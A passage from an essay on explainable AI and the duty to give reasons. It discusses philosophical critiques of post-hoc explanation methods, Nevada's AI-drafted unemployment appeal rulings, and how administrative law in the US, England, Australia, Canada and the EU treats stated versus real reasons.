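Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, try to make the separation cleaner. They argue that methods like SHAP and LIME are presented as giving motivating reasons, meaning whatever actually moved the system, but produce an approximation fitted afterwards. They would drop that claim and ask only for normative reasons. Their example is Tom, who wants to know why he is so far down the waiting list for a kidney. A table showing how much each factor contributed to his ranking would tell him nothing of moral interest.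 A justification would compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and the years of good health he could expect with those of other patients, and it might add that race and religion must never count. People would have to write it, because no amount of data can settle which moral principle should come first.

They compare this with a court of appeal, which reviews the reasons a trial judge gave without trying to discover her actual motives. Administrative law may be stricter about this. They accept that proof of a bribe would change matters.

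The essay and Baum and colleagues both put reasons first, but they disagree about whether the decision maker needs to know what led the system to its output. Herbert does, while Tom supposedly doesn't. One of the essay's own examples suggests that Tom sometimes does. In a queue of 100 patients waiting for organs, the first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties and in poor health, and the last 50 go to healthy Black patients in their twenties. The order looks indefensible. If it turned out that the hospital had drawn lots, someone could at least argue for it, though Babic and colleagues doubt that a lottery is normally a fair way to allocate organs. Whether anyone can justify the same list may therefore depend on how it was produced. The essay leaves open whether the process or the outcome should count for more.

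In *Explanation < Justification*, Gillis and Simons (2019) argue that accountability requires justification, and justification requires explanation. An institution is accountable when it must justify its conduct to someone who can sanction it if the justification is inadequate. A king who fears a revolt may govern well, but he is not accountable to his subjects because he does not have to justify his conduct to them. Gillis and Simons think the right form of explanation depends on who is justifying what to whom. They are mainly interested in companies that have to justify the design and aims of a whole system to a regulator, and they think giving technical explanations to isolated individuals can distract from that.

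Their question also separates two justifications in the disability case. The caseworker needs the evidence about cooking and washing to justify one refusal to one man. The agency needs to know how the model works across all its applicants, because it has to justify to a regulator its use of a score that counts hospital visits. She could not give the agency's justification, and nobody should expect it in her letter. David Leslie's 2019 guidance for the British public sector, *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, is closer to her position. It asks that explanations help the people who use a system's results justify their own decisions to those affected.

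### Justifications for the people affected

The man who gets the letter may question the whole scheme as well as the decision to refuse him. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that he should get an answer about the scheme too. They define a justification as an account of the norms and values behind an institution's use of a system, and they explicitly exclude generated text that rationalises a single output.

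The case for judging explanations by the reasons they let a person give rests on three claims. First, people tend to see an institution's intentions behind its software, so they ask whether an outcome is right as well as how it arose, and a list of input weights can't show whether the outcome is right. Second, a justification helps people decide whether to accept a decision or contest it, and through which channel. Third, an institution that has to write a justification will think from the design stage onwards about what it must answer for.

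This position paper relies on evidence from other work. To support its claim about acceptance, it cites a food donation project in which the people affected helped choose what the allocation system should prioritise, such as food access, income or travel time. They became more willing to accept decisions that sent a donation elsewhere, but having a say in the priorities may have mattered more to them than any justification.

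Kolářová and Schmude recommend that a justification state norms and values, include more than one point of view, invite challenge, and suit the relationship between the institution and the reader. Their worked example is a system that the Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' employability, so that counsellors could choose what support to offer. A court stopped it in 2020. One sample sheet sets out points on both sides of whether a misclassification could harm a jobseeker. Another lists the ethical principles that the agency said it had followed. Such a list is easy to write and proves little, and Kolářová and Schmude suggest adding a sheet on whether the system meets the principles in practice.

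A jobseeker could use these sheets to decide whether the scheme as a whole was objectionable, but not to find out why she was placed in her group or whether somebody had entered her work history wrongly. The paper recommends providing justifications alongside descriptive explanations, which seems right. It also warns against leaving individuals to police the system, citing cookie banners as a case where people given that job without simple tools stop paying attention and sign their rights away.

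In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that governments should put most of their effort into justifying the system as a whole. A government could justify the outcome in one case, the rule behind it, the system's goal, how well training achieved that goal, or the effects on society. Pamuk would concentrate on the last three because, she argues, an accurate explanation of a single output often makes no intuitive sense. A parent who learns that her postcode and shopping habits raised her child's risk score knows what caused the score but still can't see why it was appropriate. She can, however, judge what the government wanted the system to achieve and who is worse off as a result.

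Pamuk is also wary of counterfactual explanations. A child protection agency might tell parents that they would keep their child if they moved house or entered treatment. The parents would have little choice but to obey, without knowing why the change should help. The explanation would seem to empower them but would give the state more power over their private lives. If the agency gave its reasons instead, the parents could at least dispute them.

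### Whether a model has reasons to report

Baum and colleagues want explanations to give the system's reasons. Graff (2025) replies in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that the system has none. Graff argues that black-box models fit neither of the two main families of philosophical theories about what it is to explain something by an agent's reasons.

On the causal or dispositional theories, a person's reasons are states that produce her actions or dispose her to act, and in which she takes something to count in favour of what she does. It is unclear how a model's internal states could meet the second requirement. On the interpretative theories, a reason explanation shows how an action seemed good from the agent's point of view. Whoever offers it should be able to explain further why the agent saw things that way, which assumes an agent with recognisable concerns and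 beliefs. Graff concludes that the methods produce something more like causal explanations, and that calling them reasons may raise false expectations and encourage overreliance.

Baum and colleagues anticipated some of this. They use "reason" loosely, for information that plays a certain role in producing the output, and they say that it implies no awareness. On that definition, the snow is the model's reason for answering "wolf". The definition keeps their claim from being false, but it gives up much of what made reasons attractive. If a colleague told Herbert that the bribe counted against April, he could ask why a daughter should suffer for what her mother did, and the answer might change his mind. A weight in a model comes with no such answer. A language model added to the system would give him one, but he would again have a fluent explanation that may have nothing to do with the ranking.

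The view still holds if the reasons are Herbert's own. To settle his disagreement with the system, he needs to know which facts moved the ranking, in which direction, and whether one of them cancels another. This is causal information, which Graff's argument does not undermine. A technician could find that a Yale degree raises an applicant's rank unless there is a bribe on file, without attributing any opinion about bribery to the software. Herbert then decides whether a bribe ought to count. Similarly, once he knows about the pattern involving early leavers, he can check it against the company's staff records. If it holds up, he can give it as a reason and take responsibility for it himself.

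*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* offers another argument for having the person give the reasons. It points out that people who give a reason often then regulate their own behavior to live up to it, whereas AI explanation systems do not. A caseworker who refuses one man because he cooks without help will feel some pressure to decide differently when the next applicant cannot cook. Generating a sentence to explain a score puts no such pressure on the model.

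On the repaired view, an explanation has to direct the decision maker to facts that she can check and can properly treat as reasons. It no longer has to report anybody's reasons, and the facts need not be about the model. A tool that highlighted the relevant passage in the therapist's report would help her even if the score were based on something else, provided the screen presented the passage as evidence from the file and not as the basis of the score. The sepsis system that Buijsman describes would help a doctor in much the same way.

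Judging explanations this way also lowers the technical demands. Taylor (2023) observes in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that the moral grounds for wanting explanations often call for explanations that are difficult or impossible to get from automated systems. That is a smaller problem when a person supplies the missing part. The drawback is that the person has to do the work. The hurried caseworker will be tempted to skip it, and a ready-made sentence makes that easier, so Graff's worry about overreliance remains.

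### Good reasons for bad decisions

A more practical objection is that acceptable reasons are easy to find. In *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, Zhou and Joachims (2023) found that a decision maker could have defended either outcome in about 68% of the cases in their data.

Two honest officials can read the same borderline file differently, and that isn't a problem in itself. The danger is that an official or an agency will settle on the outcome for a bad reason and then look for a good one. If the therapist's report says that the man cooks alone but struggles to wash, an official determined to refuse him can quote the first half, and one determined to pay him can quote the second. Either letter might look fine, so a good reason in a single letter is weak evidence of a good decision. An explanation tool that always found such a reason would score very well if judged only on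 whether it gave the caseworker something to say.

Defenders can reply that adequacy has to be judged over many cases, because a reason for one decision should also apply to similar ones. If the agency tells one man it refused him because he cooks alone, but pays dozens of others who also cook alone and differ in no way that matters, then cooking alone did not decide his case. He can't discover this because he has only his own letter, but a regulator or tribunal with a few hundred letters might.

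This reply is sound but incomplete, and Zhou and Joachims also found it hard to put into practice. Comparing many cases revealed contradictions, but there was no obvious level at which they proved bad faith, because short, honest justifications leave things out and so contradict one another too. They think outside auditors may do better to examine decisions and outcomes directly than to rely on the decision maker's justifications. Consistency would not be enough either, because an agency could refuse everyone who had not been to a hospital in the past year, give that reason in every letter, and misapply the statute every time.

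## The case that explanations cannot supply a person's reasons

Suppose the benefits agency buys a better AI adviser, whose explanations are faithful to the model and give lawful reasons. The hurried caseworker still pastes a paragraph about the applicant into her letter and signs it, and nobody has thought about whether he should get the allowance. A third group of writers, mostly lawyers, thinks this is the failure that matters. They value reasons largely because having to give them makes a person think about the decision, and an explanation can't replace that thinking.

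### Four purposes of giving reasons

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues identify four purposes of giving reasons in law, and ask whether machine-generated explanations to the people affected by a decision can serve those purposes.

The first purpose of giving reasons is to improve decisions. An official who expects to write down her reasons slows down, worries about what colleagues and appeal judges will think, and leans towards decisions she can defend. Jurors give no reasons, but having to argue with one another restrains them in a different way. A model isn't under this social pressure, and a tool like SHAP runs only after the model has produced its output, so it can't improve that output. Language models that write out their reasoning first are a partial exception because the writing often improves the answer, but they still don't have to justify it to anyone afterwards.

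The second purpose is due process. A person who is given reasons knows what to dispute and can judge whether an appeal is worth the trouble, and the reviewer has a record to work from. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues say that explanation methods produce clues for an expert to follow up, and that some people would struggle with even a bar chart. The organisation also has a motive to pick whichever explanation suits it, because its interests are opposed to those of the person it has refused. *Beware of “Explanations” of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of running SHAP twice on the same credit application and getting two different sets of important features, because the method usually relies on random sampling. Still, it is too harsh to conclude that explanations cannot serve due process, since a man who learns that two earlier refusals raised his score has something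 definite to dispute, even if he needs help reading the table.

Third, giving reasons shows respect for human agency. An official who gives reasons treats the person affected as someone who can follow and criticise an argument, and she acts as a rational agent herself when she acts for reasons. If a machine decides, the official no longer exercises that agency. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that a machine can show the affected person this respect either, but leave that question to philosophers.

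In *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, Sarid and Ben-Zvi are concerned with predictions that nobody can check independently, such as a prediction that someone will reoffend. They don't object to face matching, because an official can look at the two photographs. Agencies sometimes defend systems that make such uncheckable predictions by describing the training data and the design. Sarid and Ben-Zvi compare this to an official who refuses a benefit and, when the applicant asks why, explains only who appointed her, under which law, and how she guards against bias. Her answer may be true and useful, but the applicant still doesn't know why she refused him.

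They treat this as a drawback, not a reason for a ban, and think that accuracy and speed will often outweigh it. They also fear that the drawbacks will add up. If enough public decisions rest on predictions nobody can follow, people may come to experience the state as a mysterious force, reversing what the sociologist Max Weber called the disenchantment of the world. They present this only as a danger, and it is unclear how to measure it.

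The fourth purpose is authority, because people accept decisions more readily when they hear reasons. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues worry most about this purpose because AI explanations serve it well. They cite an experiment in which people were more willing to comply with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. Language models also write coherent explanations even for wrong answers. A human official who gains acceptance by giving reasons has had to take at least some care, and her reasons limit how she can decide the next case. An explanation tool can gain the same acceptance without that care or that limit.

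Their argument mostly assumes that a machine has replaced the official. In *Lost in Translation*, a longer version, Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023) describe the right to explanation as a tool made for dealings between humans. When an AI only advises, a human official still decides, and she can still feel pressure to decide well. Whether she does depends on what the AI gives her. Writing the reasons herself is supposed to make her careful, and she still has to do that if the AI highlights a passage, but not if it produces a finished letter.

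### Explanations made after the fact

In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen (2023) object instead that the leading methods for explaining opaque models are "insincere-by-design".

In their example, a judge denies a prisoner parole, and the prisoner asks her clerk why. The clerk sees from that morning's decisions that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. He tells the prisoner that the judge refused him parole because he has no diploma. The clerk does not know whether the judge considered diplomas. If the successful prisoners had all worn blue T-shirts, that pattern would have fitted the data equally well, and only the clerk's knowledge of what judges normally consider would have stopped him from offering it as the reason. The prisoner may now spend a year earning a diploma that makes no difference. An honest clerk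 would have said that he didn't know the judge's reason, but that her decision was defensible on several grounds.

The comparison somewhat understates what LIME and SHAP can do. They run the model on altered inputs, whereas a clerk can't ask the judge to decide the same case again with a diploma added. The methods would usually show that T-shirts made no difference.

Babic and Cohen's other example survives this objection. In it, a hypothetical law school admits students by test score and college grades, using a neural network that makes 6 mistakes on 150 applicants. A weighted sum of the two numbers makes 9, but anyone can understand it. To explain the network, the school draws a straight line that closely follows the network's curved boundary for average applicants. According to the line, an applicant with a test score of 175 needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires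 3.4. The school could draw a new line for each applicant, as LIME does, but then two rejected applicants could compare explanations and find that each would have been admitted under the other's.

Hadfield would reply that a refused applicant is owed a legitimate reason, which need not be the one that produced the decision. Babic and Cohen answer with the example of a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and cites their lack of remorse, but never holds a lack of remorse against white defendants. The judge gives a proper reason for each sentence, but the sentences together show discrimination. People also use the reasons they hear to plan. A pilot flying behind another needs to know the real reason the leader slows down, because relying on a merely acceptable one could cause a crash the next time.

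The two authors softened their position in a 2026 essay with Savulescu. They still object to presenting an approximation as the real reason, but they are willing to do without the real reason.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that after-the-fact explanations may also shift blame. People blame those who act on bad reasons, so a system that appears to give reasons may seem like a suitable target for blame. Counterfactual explanations can push blame onto the decision subject. Telling the man in a letter that he would have received the allowance if he had visited a hospital suggests that the refusal was partly his own doing. Both effects benefit the company that built the system by directing blame away from it.

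The evidence for this is indirect. Lima and colleagues draw on earlier studies, including one in which people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. They infer that explanations would increase the blame, which is plausible but needs to be tested directly. They also note that the organisations and people who use a system may receive blame that belongs to its designers because they are closer to the harm. An explanation that makes it fair to blame Herbert, the manager in Baum and colleagues' example, could also make it convenient to blame him for the designers' faults.

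### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada is trying something close to the pasted letter. People who dispute a decision on their unemployment benefit get a Zoom hearing before an appeals referee, and the state had a large backlog. It began working with Google in September 2023, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). A language model compares the hearing transcript with earlier cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision, which the referee is supposed to verify. The state did not train its own model. Gizmodo reported that the system looks up material in a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals.

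In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, Pasquale (2025) uses this system to argue that thinking is a duty officials cannot delegate. The state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Agreeing with the draft is easier than disagreeing, because a referee who agrees signs it, while one who disagrees has to revise it and the agency investigates the discrepancy.

Pasquale accepts that the draft may contain good reasons. But he argues that a ruling is supposed to show that somebody engaged with the case and with what the claimant said, and a signature on a model's text doesn't show that. He cites *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case that required a minister to consider people's submissions himself rather than rely only on a summary. The referee's attention matters even more because an appeal may not correct a factual mistake. Experts he cites warned that a Nevada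 court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's.

The system took longer to arrive than expected. Fortune (2024) reported that August that the state had a $1 million contract and was expected to start using the tool within months. But its accuracy was disappointing, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, and the agency held it back. A summary on the news aggregator Ground News says the contract required a 90% success rate and tests on old appeals revealed errors. By March 2026 the agency was rolling the tool out at a total cost of $2.6 million, according to an Associated Press report in Arab Times, *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026). *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, complains that claimants can't opt out and may not know that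 a model drafted their ruling.

The agency deserves credit for the delay, since it could have released the tool and left the referees to catch the errors. The Ground News summary also says that two state workers verify each recommendation before a referee signs. But if a 90% success rate means what it appears to mean, one draft in ten could be wrong, and in those cases the claimant needs a referee who is paying attention.

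A critic quoted in Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* said the state would save the time it hoped for only if the review was very cursory. Whether a quick review is adequate depends on what the referee has already done. Five minutes may be enough to check that the draft matches her decision if she ran the hearing and made up her mind before opening it. But if the draft is her first contact with the case, she could hardly read the transcript in that time.

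### What these writers want instead

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues admit they have no alternative. Babic and Cohen want a presumption in favour of interpretable models, which designers could overcome with evidence that an opaque model would do better. They would not require interpretable models for every task, because some, such as reading medical images, may need opaque ones. For organ allocation and criminal justice, however, they would give up some accuracy, "perhaps even a lot", to see the real basis of a decision. Lima and colleagues also prefer interpretable models, and want binding regulation to stop designers from escaping responsibility.

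Using an interpretable model, as Rudin advocates, resolves the complaint about insincerity. The complaint about deliberation remains, because a caseworker can paste the model's rules into a letter as thoughtlessly as any other explanation.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi suggest that agencies should use opaque predictions only where a statute expressly allows it. An official who is legally required to assess whether someone is dangerous must explain how the prediction helped her assess that particular person, which will be hard. If the law instead requires her to use the prediction, she can easily explain how she did her duty. This would make the decision easier to defend legally, but the person affected would understand it no better.

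Pasquale's remedy best fits the argument about deliberation. In many cases, he would require a human to give reasons that respond to the claimant's own arguments. He would leave simple, low-stakes matters to machines, such as a ticket for a driver filmed running a red light or an application for a fishing licence, as long as people can quickly appeal to a human. Nevada turned to Google because it had too few referees for its backlog. Where there are too many cases for officials to think about, Pasquale says, the government may need more officials.

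### Are human reasons any better?

One reply is that human decision makers are black boxes too. John Zerilli and his co-authors argue that critics hold algorithms to a double standard, demanding transparency they don't expect from people.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi deal well with the crudest version, which says that nobody can explain a decision in terms of brain chemistry either. Like Hadfield, they think such an explanation is irrelevant. The law asks for the considerations a person acted on, and people can usually state them. They have more trouble with the version that says people make up their reasons afterwards. They reply that people generally know what moved them, and that occasional mistakes don't make human thought a mystery. But the office workers ranked urgency first when effort had predicted their choices, which suggests that such mistakes may be fairly common.

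Babic and Cohen concede that judges often can't identify their real reasons. They argue that nobody should demand from judges what they can't do, but that it is fair to demand models whose workings anyone can read, because designers can build them. Like Rudin's argument, this doesn't easily extend to language models. But although an agency can't choose a different kind of human mind, it can choose a different model, or none.

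A better answer doesn't require people to know themselves so well. A caseworker's stated reasons can be useful even if they don't accurately describe why she decided as she did. While writing the letter, she may find that she can't reconcile a refusal with the therapist's report, and change her mind. Afterwards, a tribunal can question her about what she wrote. But writing the letter can change her mind only if she does it herself, before the decision is final.

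The other reply is that officials have always signed things written by their staff, such as judges' clerks and ministers' departments. Pasquale responds that a clerk reasons about a world she has some experience of, while a language model only predicts the next word and can't appreciate what losing would mean to the claimant. This response relies on a contested view of language models, and a referee can check whether a draft gets the facts and the law right without taking a side on that view. His second response is that the law may require decision makers to know the arguments themselves, no matter who prepared the summary. That is more persuasive, but it rules out signing a clerk's draft unread just as much, and it allows a model's draft that the referee has tested against her own view of the case.

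A judge who relies on a clerk's draft can still question someone who has spent hours with the file. When a model writes the draft and the referee barely reads it, nobody has studied the file that closely. A single model may also repeat the same mistake in every similar appeal, whereas mistakes vary from clerk to clerk.

Some rubber-stamping may be worth having anyway. Pasquale cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who argues that it can deliver decent decisions at a tolerable cost when officials have too much work. Quicker decisions would matter to claimants who wait months for money they are owed. Samaha has also considered "thoughtfulness audits" to catch officials who sign without thinking, but he has reservations. Audits cost money, and rubber-stamping is hard to define and harder to prove, since a ruling looks the same whether the referee spent an hour or a minute on it.

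## Whether administrative law asks for good reasons or for the real ones

A careful caseworker and a hurried one can send an applicant the same refusal letter, even though only the careful one refused him for the reason it gives. If the law requires only good reasons, a court has to treat the two letters alike. If it requires the caseworker's real reasons, the hurried caseworker has acted unlawfully, though the applicant may struggle to prove it.

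Administrative law is the set of rules that public authorities must follow when making decisions, and that courts use to review those decisions. Babic and colleagues likened their approach to an appeal court reviewing a judge's stated reasons without looking for her motives. Courts that review officials often go further, but how far depends on the country.

### Reasons that arrive too late

The best-known American rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company were reorganising it under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator, and bought preferred stock in the company while the SEC was considering their plans. The SEC accepted that they had bought the stock honestly, openly and at a fair price. It still refused to let them exchange those shares for stock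 in the new company, as 6,000 other holders could, and made them give the shares up at cost plus interest.

The SEC said it was only applying principles that courts had already established for people in positions of trust. The Court found that no such principle barred these purchases. In court, the SEC's lawyers made the better argument that the SEC had studied many reorganisations and knew how managers could exploit their control over the timing. The Court agreed that the SEC had broad powers to deal with such abuses. But the SEC had not relied on those powers when it made the order, and the Court would judge the order only by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

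Lawyers call this ban on after-the-fact reasons the *Chenery* rule. The Court pointed out that an appeal court may uphold a lower court's correct result on a different ground, because sending the case back would waste time. But an appeal court may not make a factual finding that only a jury can make. Congress had likewise given this judgment to the SEC, so neither the SEC's lawyers nor the judges could make it for the agency.

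The SEC reconsidered the case and turned the managers down again, this time drawing on its own experience, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947. The commissioners may have wanted the same result all along, but the *Chenery* rule did not require them to reveal their motives, only to adopt the reason themselves when they made the decision. The hurried caseworker would probably pass this test, since her sentence about the therapist's report was in the letter when she signed it.

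*Chenery Unmasked* criticizes this rule, which can send people back to the same agency for the same answer. It argues that the Court was wrong to state the rule without exceptions, because relying on later reasons is sometimes sensible. Courts have responded by "cheating" on the rule, which has left the law confused. According to the article, judges created the rule to encourage responsible agencies and efficient courts, and the Constitution does not require it. The article argues that judges should replace it with a more flexible test of what is reasonable in each case. Kevin Stack disagrees about the Constitution in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*. He notes that courts regularly uphold laws on grounds that Congress never stated, and argues that courts are stricter with agencies for reasons beyond distrust of their lawyers. He links this strictness to the constitutional limits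 on Congress's power to delegate.

The critics have a good point about cases in which the law allows only one result. If the file plainly shows that a man can cook and wash, sending his case back just leaves him uncertain for a few more months. The Court's reasoning in *Chenery* hardly applies there, because it concerned judgments that only the agency could make. The argument for strictness is better when an official had a real choice, and AI advisers strengthen it. A language model can write a respectable reason for an old decision in seconds, and, as Zhou and Joachims found, such reasons often exist for either outcome. If agencies could add reasons freely in court, they would have little incentive to think of them before deciding.

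### Good reasons and contrived ones

*Chenery* settles when an agency must give its reasons and who must give them. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983) addresses how good those reasons have to be. American cars had to have seat belts from the late 1960s, but too few people wore them, so in 1977 the government ordered carmakers to phase in devices that work without any action by the passenger, either airbags or automatic belts. The road safety agency estimated that these could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

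The agency had expected airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 it was clear that manufacturers would instead fit automatic belts in about 99%, and that owners could easily detach most of these belts permanently. The agency concluded that the requirement, which would cost about $1 billion, might achieve very little, and withdrew it.

The agency's conclusion did not follow from its reasons, even if those reasons were sincere. If detachable belts were the problem, it could have required airbags, or belts that people couldn't detach. The Supreme Court also faulted it for ignoring that a passenger too lazy to put on an ordinary belt would also be too lazy to detach an automatic one.

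Under *State Farm*, an agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It normally fails if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, overlooks an important part of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is simply implausible. For example, a caseworker who counts the applicant's postcode against him relies on an unintended factor, and one who writes about cooking but forgets about washing overlooks an important part of the problem.

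An official could meet the requirements of both cases by stating an excellent reason on time, even if it had nothing to do with her decision. The U.S. Supreme Court faced this problem in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, wanted the 2020 census to ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Department of Justice needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

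The decision was defensible on the evidence. Adding the citizenship question would have reduced the number of people whose citizenship the Census Bureau had to estimate from about 35 million to 13.8 million. The Court held that Ross had weighed the benefits and risks reasonably.

But internal documents showed that Ross had begun working on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was considering voting rights. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question and thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". Staff first asked the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office to request it. The Department of Justice later agreed to do so, but only after Ross himself had contacted the Attorney General. The Court concluded that the stated reason seemed "contrived" and sent the decision back to the Commerce Department. It did not rule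 that the question itself was unlawful.

So a court can reject a good reason because it is not the real one. But the Court kept this exception narrow. Judges normally look only at the explanation the agency gave at the time, and an agency may have other, unstated motives, including political ones. Judges inquire into officials' thinking only on a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision merely because it doubted the agency's sincerity. He thought the documents proved at most that Ross had additional reasons. Justice Samuel Alito, in a passage quoted in WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*, denied that judges could ask whether Ross's stated reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons".

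An applicant for a disability allowance would find the exception hard to use. He has only one letter, while the challengers in the census case had more than 12,000 pages of internal material. The agency's software might help him if it records when the caseworker opened the therapist's report and when she accepted the recommendation. If the log showed that she never opened the report, she would find that hard to explain. But haste isn't the same as bad faith, and it is hard to say whether an American court would treat it as bad faith.

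Eidelson's *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court* gives a different account of why courts should care about real reasons. He reads the census case together with a 2020 ruling on DACA, a policy that protected some immigrants who had come to the country as children. The Trump administration ended DACA on the mistaken ground that the law required it to. When it later offered policy reasons, the Court refused to consider them. In both cases, Eidelson argues, the majority wanted the administration to take responsibility for its choice so that the public could hold it to account. The majority therefore rejected explanations that came too late, shifted responsibility elsewhere or were a pretext.

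Eidelson helped represent some of the challengers in the DACA case, and he concedes that some objections to this approach are serious. His argument also concerns national policies that voters can punish officials for, and a single refused allowance is not one of those. Still, an agency that says "the system recommended refusal" shifts responsibility in much the same way as one that says "the law left us no choice". An agency that buys a scoring system and sets its cutoff has made a choice, and it should have to defend that choice as its own.

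### Adequate reasons and sufficient inquiry in England

English law has no general duty to give reasons, but statutes and judges require them for many decisions, including those on housing and planning. The leading statement of what makes reasons adequate comes from a 2004 planning case, *South Bucks District Council v Porter*. A planning inspector had allowed a Gypsy woman in very poor health to stay in her mobile home on protected land. The council argued that his reasons were inadequate, but the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld them. It said that reasons can be short but must let the reader understand why the official decided the main disputed points as he did.

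Even a short reason must be the one the official acted on. In *Ermakov* (1995), Westminster council refused to house a man who said harassment had driven his family from their home in Greece. In its letter, the council said it had been unable to confirm the harassment. After the man went to court, a housing officer swore that he had believed the story but thought the family could reasonably have stayed. Either reason might have justified the refusal. The Court of Appeal would not let the council replace the first with the second, because later evidence may clarify the original reasons but not normally replace them.

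English judges also look beyond the letter to the inquiries the decision maker made. The duty to inquire is named after the House of Lords' decision in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v. Tameside MBC* (1976). In May 1976, voters in Tameside, near Manchester, elected a council that had promised to keep the area's five grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. The previous council had planned to abolish them that September. The education secretary thought it was too late to change course and ordered the new council to carry out the old plan. The law allowed him to do this only if he was "satisfied" that the council was acting unreasonably.

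The new plan meant choosing pupils for 240 places, out of an intake of about 3,000, within three months, and teachers had threatened not to cooperate. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister had done neither properly. He should have asked whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. He had also not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers.

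Lord Wilberforce said that when a minister's judgment depends on facts, a court must ask whether those facts exist and whether the minister took them into account. If either condition fails, the decision can be challenged even if the minister made it honestly. If the benefits officer honestly misreads the therapist's report, the resulting decision can be challenged on similar grounds.

### The minister's own mind and the panel's own path

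Australian courts come closest to requiring the real reasons. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), the case Pasquale uses against Nevada's draft rulings, a minister had imposed a 25-year ban on building a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia, to protect a site said to be sacred to Aboriginal women. The statute required him to consider the several hundred submissions from the public. Some described beliefs that only women were supposed to read about, so he left those to a female member of his staff.

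The Federal Court set the ban aside. It said that considering a submission takes "an active intellectual process", and the minister had to go through that process himself. His staff could help, for instance by sorting the letters, but they could not consider them for him. The court did not say that the ban was a bad idea, and a minister who had read everything might lawfully have reached the same decision for the same stated reasons.

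*Wingfoot v Kocak* (2013) applies a similar idea to written reasons. A statute in the state of Victoria required a panel of doctors to explain its opinion on a worker's neck injury. The High Court of Australia held that the panel had to set out the path of reasoning it had actually followed, in enough detail for a court to see whether it had made a legal error. The panel did not have to explain why it disagreed with other doctors.

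Under a duty like this, the hurried caseworker's letter would be false in the respect that matters, because she signed it on the basis of a score of 0.72 and did not use the therapist's report. The careful caseworker could honestly write two paragraphs about the report without mentioning the adviser. If she had granted the allowance, then by analogy with the other doctors, she wouldn't have to explain why she disagreed with the score.

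Canadian courts require real reasons in a weaker sense, closer to the *Chenery* rule. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false identities. Almost everyone born in Canada is a citizen, but the law makes an exception for the children of foreign governments' diplomats and employees. The registrar of citizenship adopted a junior analyst's report and cancelled Vavilov's citizenship certificate under that exception. In *Canada v Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada found her decision unreasonable because she had not addressed strong signs, in the surrounding law and in earlier cases, that the exception covered only the children of people with diplomatic immunity.

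When Canadian officials must give reasons, they have to justify the decision themselves, in the reasons they give to the person affected. The judges said it is not enough that someone could justify the outcome. A court may read those reasons together with the file, but it may not replace a flawed basis with a better one. A plausible paragraph from an AI adviser would therefore not make up for a caseworker's bad letter if it was first produced at the hearing. If she had pasted the paragraph into the letter, a Canadian court would mainly examine whether it justified the decision.

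### Reasons in the European Union

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) requires EU legal acts to state the reasons they are based on. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the duty to give reasons part of a right to good administration. EU judges treat missing reasons and wrong reasons as separate faults, so an authority whose decision is right on the merits can still lose for failing to explain it.

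A 1991 case, *Technische Universität München*, shows how this applies to an authority that depends on advice. The university wanted to import an electron microscope from Japan without paying customs duty. The European Commission refused because a group of experts had advised it that a European instrument would do the job equally well. The Commission always followed the group's opinion because it had no other source of information. The Court of Justice ruled the decision invalid. The Commission had a duty to examine the case carefully and impartially, and it couldn't do that through experts who lacked the necessary technical knowledge. It had also failed to hear the university or to give adequate reasons.

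The ruling on experts would need little rewording to cover AI advisers. An authority that always follows its adviser has to make sure the adviser is competent. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, finds that the duty to give reasons is a useful starting point when EU bodies rely on AI but leaves several points unclear.

In all of these cases, the judges asked how a person or an institution had decided, such as what the SEC relied on, what the minister had read, or how the panel reached its opinion. An explanation can describe exactly how a model works without answering any of those questions, so these courts do not mean faithfulness to the model when they ask for real reasons, at least when a person makes the decision.

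### Ms Tramp's licence

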